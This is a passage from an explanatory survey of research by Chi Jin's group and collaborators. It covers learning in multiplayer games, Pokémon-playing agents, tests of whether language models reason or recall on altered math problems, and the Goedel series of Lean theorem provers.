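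The assumption of identical opponents is close to true on a large gaming site that matches players at random. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Principled Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Symmetric Games* (2024), proves that in an n-player game, the expected payoff against random members of a pool of N players differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from the expected payoff against copies of the pool's average strategy. For a four-player game and a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof doesn't cover opponents who collude or a small group that meets repeatedly.

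The right algorithm depends on how fast the opponents change:

- If they don't change, the learner can use Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its loss. After T rounds, the average payoff falls short of the best response by about 1/√T.
- If they change slowly, the learner can use a method that combines copies of Hedge started at different times, so that old data doesn't dominate. The shortfall is about (V/T)^(1/3), where V is the total change in the payoffs over all rounds.
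- If they change faster, the learner can simply repeat what one opponent did in the previous round. This secures an equal share to within (V + 1)/T.

With 10,000 rounds and V = 100, the formulas give a shortfall of about 0.2 for the second method and about 0.01 for copying. But the shortfall for copying is measured only against breaking even, while that for the second method is measured against the best response in every round, so the second method can win. Ge and colleagues proved that neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

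They also tested Hedge against several versions of self-play. In the odd-one-out game, the two opponents picked 1 in 51% of rounds, so always picking 1 gains about 0.02 per round and always picking 0 loses about as much. Hedge chose 1 in all 100 runs. The self-play methods chose 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, even when they started from the opponents' actual strategy. In a 30-player game whose only equilibrium does badly against the chosen opponents, self-play lost an average of 12.67 per round, while Hedge won 1 per round.

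Self-play has nevertheless produced very strong programs for six-player poker and four-player Mahjong. Those programs also look several moves ahead, which the experiments left out. The results disprove any general guarantee for self-play, but they don't show how often it fails in games people play, because Ge and colleagues designed the test games to expose its weaknesses. The strategies Hedge learned were also easy to exploit once an opponent could respond to them.

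### Pokémon

A Pokémon battle is a two-player zero-sum game, so a Nash strategy would be a good one, but the game is far too large to compute one. Each player has six creatures and chooses every turn whether to attack or switch, without knowing everything about the other team. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) combines a language model with minimax search, which looks a few turns ahead and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. The language model, which needs no extra training, proposes actions for the player, predicts the opponent's replies, and scores the positions where the search stops. A simulator computes the effects of each move, and statistics from past games help estimate what the player can't see.

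With OpenAI's GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 84% of its games against the strongest rule-based program and 76% against the best earlier language-model agent. Some of these pairings had as few as 25 games, so the standard error is around 7 to 9 percentage points. Against people online, PokéChamp lost about a third of its games by running out of time and won 76% of the rest, which is roughly half of all its games. Karten and colleagues estimated that without the time-outs it would rank between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. People who knew they were facing PokéChamp noticed that it switched creatures too often, and they exploited this.

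PokéChamp takes its general framework from game theory, describing a battle as a partially observable Markov game and defining the game's Nash equilibrium. But to save time, its search considers only fixed actions, not random mixtures of them. In the earlier example of a runner and a guard, such a search would send the runner left every time, which a guard could exploit. Karten and colleagues leave open how close their method comes to the best response.

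Karten and Jin then helped organize a Pokémon competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 teams took part. The battling track had two rule sets. The team PA-Agent won under one with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and FoulPlay won under the other with tree search. Thirteen of the 16 finalist places went to teams that extended the organizers' reinforcement learning agents, which had learned from millions of human and self-play battles. Specialized systems clearly beat language models. None of the leading entries used V-Learning or the balanced algorithms for card games, whose bounds are useless for a game with about 10⁵⁶⁴ possible battle states.

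The organizers ranked agents by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all their results, because they found the site's version of Elo, the rating system used in chess, too noisy. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested eight sets of real results and found that all violated the Bradley-Terry assumption on which Elo rests. Elo and its close relatives still predicted results better than more complex systems in six of the eight, mainly because most players had played too few games for the complex systems to learn from.

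The other track was a race through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, a single-player adventure, so it tested long-term planning more than game theory. Six of 22 teams finished. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the task into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Its agent took 40 minutes, compared with 18 for an expert, 82 for an average person and 89 for the best entry that used a language model throughout. Karten and colleagues found that language models made almost no progress without added software for memory, planning and perception.

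Newer language models still trail expert players at this kind of task. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a test on the older game *Pokémon Blue*, Anthropic's Opus 5 was the fastest model. It needed 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, about four times the human record of 40,435.

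## From theory to language models that write checkable proofs

Some of Jin's students came to language models through statistics instead of games. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) worked out how much covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, worsens predictions when the true rule belongs to the family of models, a case where reweighting is unnecessary.

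Their bound on the extra error is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters on the training inputs (S) and on the new inputs (T). When the model is a straight line through the origin, each matrix reduces to the average squared input. If that average is 1 for the training inputs and 9 for the new ones, the learner needs nine times as many examples as it would without the shift, because a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error far from the origin.

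Reweighting does help in some cases. Suppose the truth is y = x² but the model can only fit straight lines. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the new inputs all lie between 1 and 2. The best line for the training data has an average squared error of about 0.089 on the new inputs. Reweighting gives zero weight to training data below 1, which reduces the error to about 0.006.

Ge and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to the model family and that the training loss has a single minimum. They argue that modern models are so flexible that the first assumption nearly always holds, but the second is not true of neural networks. Researchers therefore have to test a language model to learn how it performs on unfamiliar problems.

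### MATH-Perturb

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on altered mathematical problems to see whether the models reason or recall. Kaixuan Huang led the work, and Ge, Tang, Li and Jin were among the 18 authors.

They started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students rewrote each problem twice, changing as little as possible, to make a simple version that the original method still solves and a hard version that needs a more difficult method. Both versions have new answers, so a model that repeats the original answer will be wrong.

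| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, did worse on the hard versions. That alone is weak evidence of recall, since the hard versions are harder by design. MetaMath-13B, a small model for mathematics, provides clearer evidence. On problems from the part of MATH used for training, its score fell from 32% to 7% after only simple changes. On problems from the part reserved for testing, it scored 5% before the changes and 8% after.

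Huang and colleagues also read the wrong answers. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This puts the second speaker in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 trials, and in about three of the ten failures it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. From a manual check of 20 errors, they estimated that this kind of recall caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few errors.

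### The case for formal proof

MATH-Perturb could grade each response by its final answer, but a proof has to be checked at every step, and a bad step can be easy to miss among pages of good ones. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, does this without a human grader. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows.

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring proofs that a machine can check. Machines can't easily verify reasoning in ordinary language, which makes that reasoning unreliable in practice and better models harder to train. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that people must spend more time checking proofs as AI systems produce more of them.

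Arora (2026) makes a more ambitious argument in the Harvard lecture *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, which asks whether AI systems can surpass the experts who supplied their training data. Arora proposes that they could do so through self-improvement, in which a model generates its own problems and learns from attempts that a proof checker has verified. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports an earlier talk in which Arora expected proof assistants to replace the people who label solutions as right or wrong.

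In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in ordinary language, enough for gold. This weakened one argument for Lean. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had used Lean to reach silver-medal standard. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute recalled that Lean had then been the only way to do well at the IMO, and observed that this was changing. The organizers had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version, but the company declined. OpenAI's Noam Brown explained, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that the company was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean".

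Jin drew the same contrast in a post on 30 July 2025, writing that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had used informal methods, while AlphaProof and ByteDance had won their medals with Lean and specialized geometry software. Formal systems did nearly as well. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* credits the start-up Harmonic with formal proofs of five problems and ByteDance with four. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was a poor test because five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder.

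The gold medals showed that a model can find such proofs without Lean, but the proofs were no easier to check. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medalists graded each of OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on the score.

### Goedel-Prover

People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language, so the team behind the first Goedel-Prover had to make its own training data. Yong Lin and Tang were the joint first authors. They began with autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, and trained two translators with different styles. From 928,000 problems, these produced two usable translations of 760,000 and one of 123,000, or 1.64 million statements in all. Each had to pass Lean's syntax check, and another language model had to judge that it matched the original. The team then added 140,000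 existing statements and trained the prover by expert iteration:

1. The current prover writes 16 proofs of each statement.
2. Lean checks them.
3. The team adds one accepted proof of each solved statement to the training data.
4. They train a new prover on all the proofs collected so far.

An existing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote the proofs for the first round. After eight rounds, the collection held proofs of more than 800,000 statements. In each round, writing the proofs took 6 hours on 64 graphics processors, and verifying them took 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors.

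Researchers usually score provers by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, all 32 attempts fail with probability 0.95³², or about 19%, so pass@32 is about 81%. But provers with the same average success rate can have different pass@32 scores. A prover with a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest also succeeds in 5% of its attempts, but its pass@32 is only about 48%.

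Extra attempts can make the final answer worse when a reward model that makes mistakes selects it, as in best-of-N sampling. Lean does not make such mistakes when checking proofs, so extra attempts only use more computing time.

Lin and colleagues reported that Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of the test half of miniF2F, a set of high school competition problems stated in Lean, with 32 attempts per problem (pass@32). The best earlier open model of this type scored 50.0%. On PutnamBench, which draws on the much harder undergraduate Putnam competition, Goedel-Prover solved 7 of 644 problems with 512 attempts at each and ranked first in early 2025.

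The team first counted eight solutions, then withdrew one because the formal statement was wrong. Lean checks the proof, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. If a translator makes a and b natural numbers by mistake, the false claim that a − b is never negative becomes trivial to prove.

### Simple combinations of inequalities

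The prover also had a weakness similar to the one reported in *MATH-Perturb*. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng et al., 2025), which Jin and Arora co-wrote, started from 75 inequalities that follow from standard results. Some of the new problems were made by multiplying an inequality by a copy of itself in new variables. For positive x and y, x² + 1 ≥ 2x would become (x² + 1)(y² + 1) ≥ 4xy, which anyone who can prove the original inequality can also prove.

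On the 25 problems that use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, Goedel-Prover's pass@32 fell from 48.6% on the originals to 0.4% on the doubled versions. With 3,200 attempts, it solved 15 originals and one doubled version. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's pass@32 fell less, from 75.0% to 58.6%, possibly because its developers had trained it to break problems into parts.

Most models still struggled when Zhao and colleagues put a proof of the original inequality in the prompt. Training Goedel-Prover on about 8,000 proofs of altered inequalities raised its score to 56% on doubled versions of the inequalities used in training, but barely helped with others. OpenAI's o3 reliably split similar problems into parts when working in ordinary language. The provers also often described the right strategy in their comments, but their Lean code used brute-force algebra instead.

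### Goedel-Prover-V2

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) began by improving the data. People who checked a sample of the unsolved statements in the first collection found that more than 80% were bad translations, so many of the prover's failures were due to the statements it was given. The new translator succeeded on 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for a competing one.

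Like the robot in the maze, a model trained by expert iteration has no success to learn from if every attempt at a problem fails. Scaffolded data synthesis addresses this by adding problems of intermediate difficulty. When a proof fails, a Lean command extracts the subgoals it left open, and these become new training problems. Some of them are false, so the team also includes their negations. Separately, a general language model writes easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones.

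The team's second addition was training the model to correct its own proofs using Lean's error messages, which show where a proof goes wrong. Scores fell considerably when the model could revise its proofs but not see the messages, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more tries. With five revisions and more room for text, the model reached 92.7% on miniF2F at pass@32, slightly more than it achieved in 8,192 attempts without revision.

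Late in training, the model's proofs became less varied. It succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts at each, which can happen when a prover gets better at some problems and can no longer solve others. The team addressed this with model averaging, which replaces each parameter with a weighted average of its values before and after training. An intermediate weight gave the best results over many attempts.

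In August 2025, the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on miniF2F at pass@32 and 90.4% with two rounds of self-correction. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 82.4%. On PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems with 184 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek's model solved 47 with 1,024. But the team had used DeepSeek's provers to write the initial training proofs for its own model. *Goedel-Prover-V2* also acknowledges that ByteDance's closed Seed-Prover had solved 331 PutnamBench problems, probably with far more computing.

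### Reuse by others and the loss of tool use

Other researchers soon used the released model as a component. In the Hilbert system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divides a theorem into smaller claims and Goedel-Prover-V2 proves them. Jin welcomed Hilbert in October 2025 as a new state of the art. It solved 70.0% of PutnamBench, against about 13% for Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, so most of the improvement came from Gemini's planning and many more attempts. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that first has Goedel-Prover-V2 try a direct proof and divides the theorem only if that fails.

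In both systems, other software decides when to call the prover. The prover itself could no longer call tools, such as a search engine for theorems. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Hongzhou Lin of Amazon (not Yong Lin) and colleagues (2026) traced this loss to the prover's training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. On a general test of tool use, the base model scored 89.4% and the specialized prover scored nearly zero.

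Chung and colleagues restored the ability with further training. They had the base model search Lean's library of theorems and Goedel-Prover-V2 write the proofs, then kept the examples in which a proof passed and used a theorem from the search. Training on 100 of these examples restored the general score to 83.8%, although none involved tools outside Lean. The 100 were carefully selected from 18,000, and the model went through them 128 times.

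The effect on proving was mixed. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the version of the prover without reinforcement learning solved 48 of 186 problems, up from 40. On miniF2F, the final version's score fell from 87.7% to 83.2%.

### Goedel-Architect

Jui-Hui Chung and Ziyang Cai led Goedel-Architect, the group's main system of 2026. It runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model that anyone can download, instead of a Goedel-trained model. It organizes the work around a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas (intermediate claims) that shows which claims each proof may use.

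The model writes the blueprint in Lean without proofs, then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a theorem search. If it fails to prove a lemma, it records what went wrong and may propose smaller steps or prove that the lemma is false. It then revises the blueprint, keeps the finished proofs, and tries again.

A lemma for one Putnam problem stated that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function. The model disproved it with the function that is always 0, and the next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. False lemmas of this kind turned up in 292 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which had grown since 2025.

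With one blueprint per problem and up to 16 revisions, Chung, Cai and colleagues solved 75.6% of PutnamBench for $294, or 44 cents a problem. They call this pass@1, but each attempt includes many calls to the model, so it isn't comparable with pass@1 for a prover that writes a single proof. On 200 of the problems, the same language model solved 6.5% when it wrote each proof in one go and 54.5% when it could use tools, both in 32 attempts. With the blueprint it solved 76.0%.

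Some problems also required a proof in ordinary language as a guide. The system failed on nine olympiad and Putnam problems in 4 to 12 runs each, but solved all nine after Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied informal proofs. With informal proofs from DeepSeek's models, the PutnamBench score rose to 88.8%. The two approaches that competed at the 2025 IMO therefore work well together, since the system can take the idea from a natural-language proof and check the result in Lean.

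These figures date from June 2026, when Chung, Cai and colleagues noted that some systems had already passed 99% on PutnamBench, though all of them were closed or relied on expensive models.

### Proofs about programs

Zenan Li of ETH Zürich and Ziran Yang of Princeton led a related project on verifying software, with Jin as last author. Unlike testing, which can miss errors, a proof covers every permitted input. In *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a program with a precondition on its input and a postcondition on its output, and has to prove in Lean that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does.

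An 8-billion-parameter model first splits the goal into lemmas. A split scores zero unless Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the goal and random tests find no counterexample to any of them. For a split that passes both checks, the score measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, based on the number of logical and program operations in each. If a goal with 18 operations splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, the score is roughly 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. This score is the reward in training and also guides the proof search.

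Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, while the best competitor proved about 24%. Goedel-Code-Prover had an advantage in this comparison because it could revise its work after errors, while most competitors wrote whole proofs in up to 128 separate attempts.

As with translated mathematics, a proof shows only that the formal statement holds, and that statement may not capture what was intended. For example, if the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.
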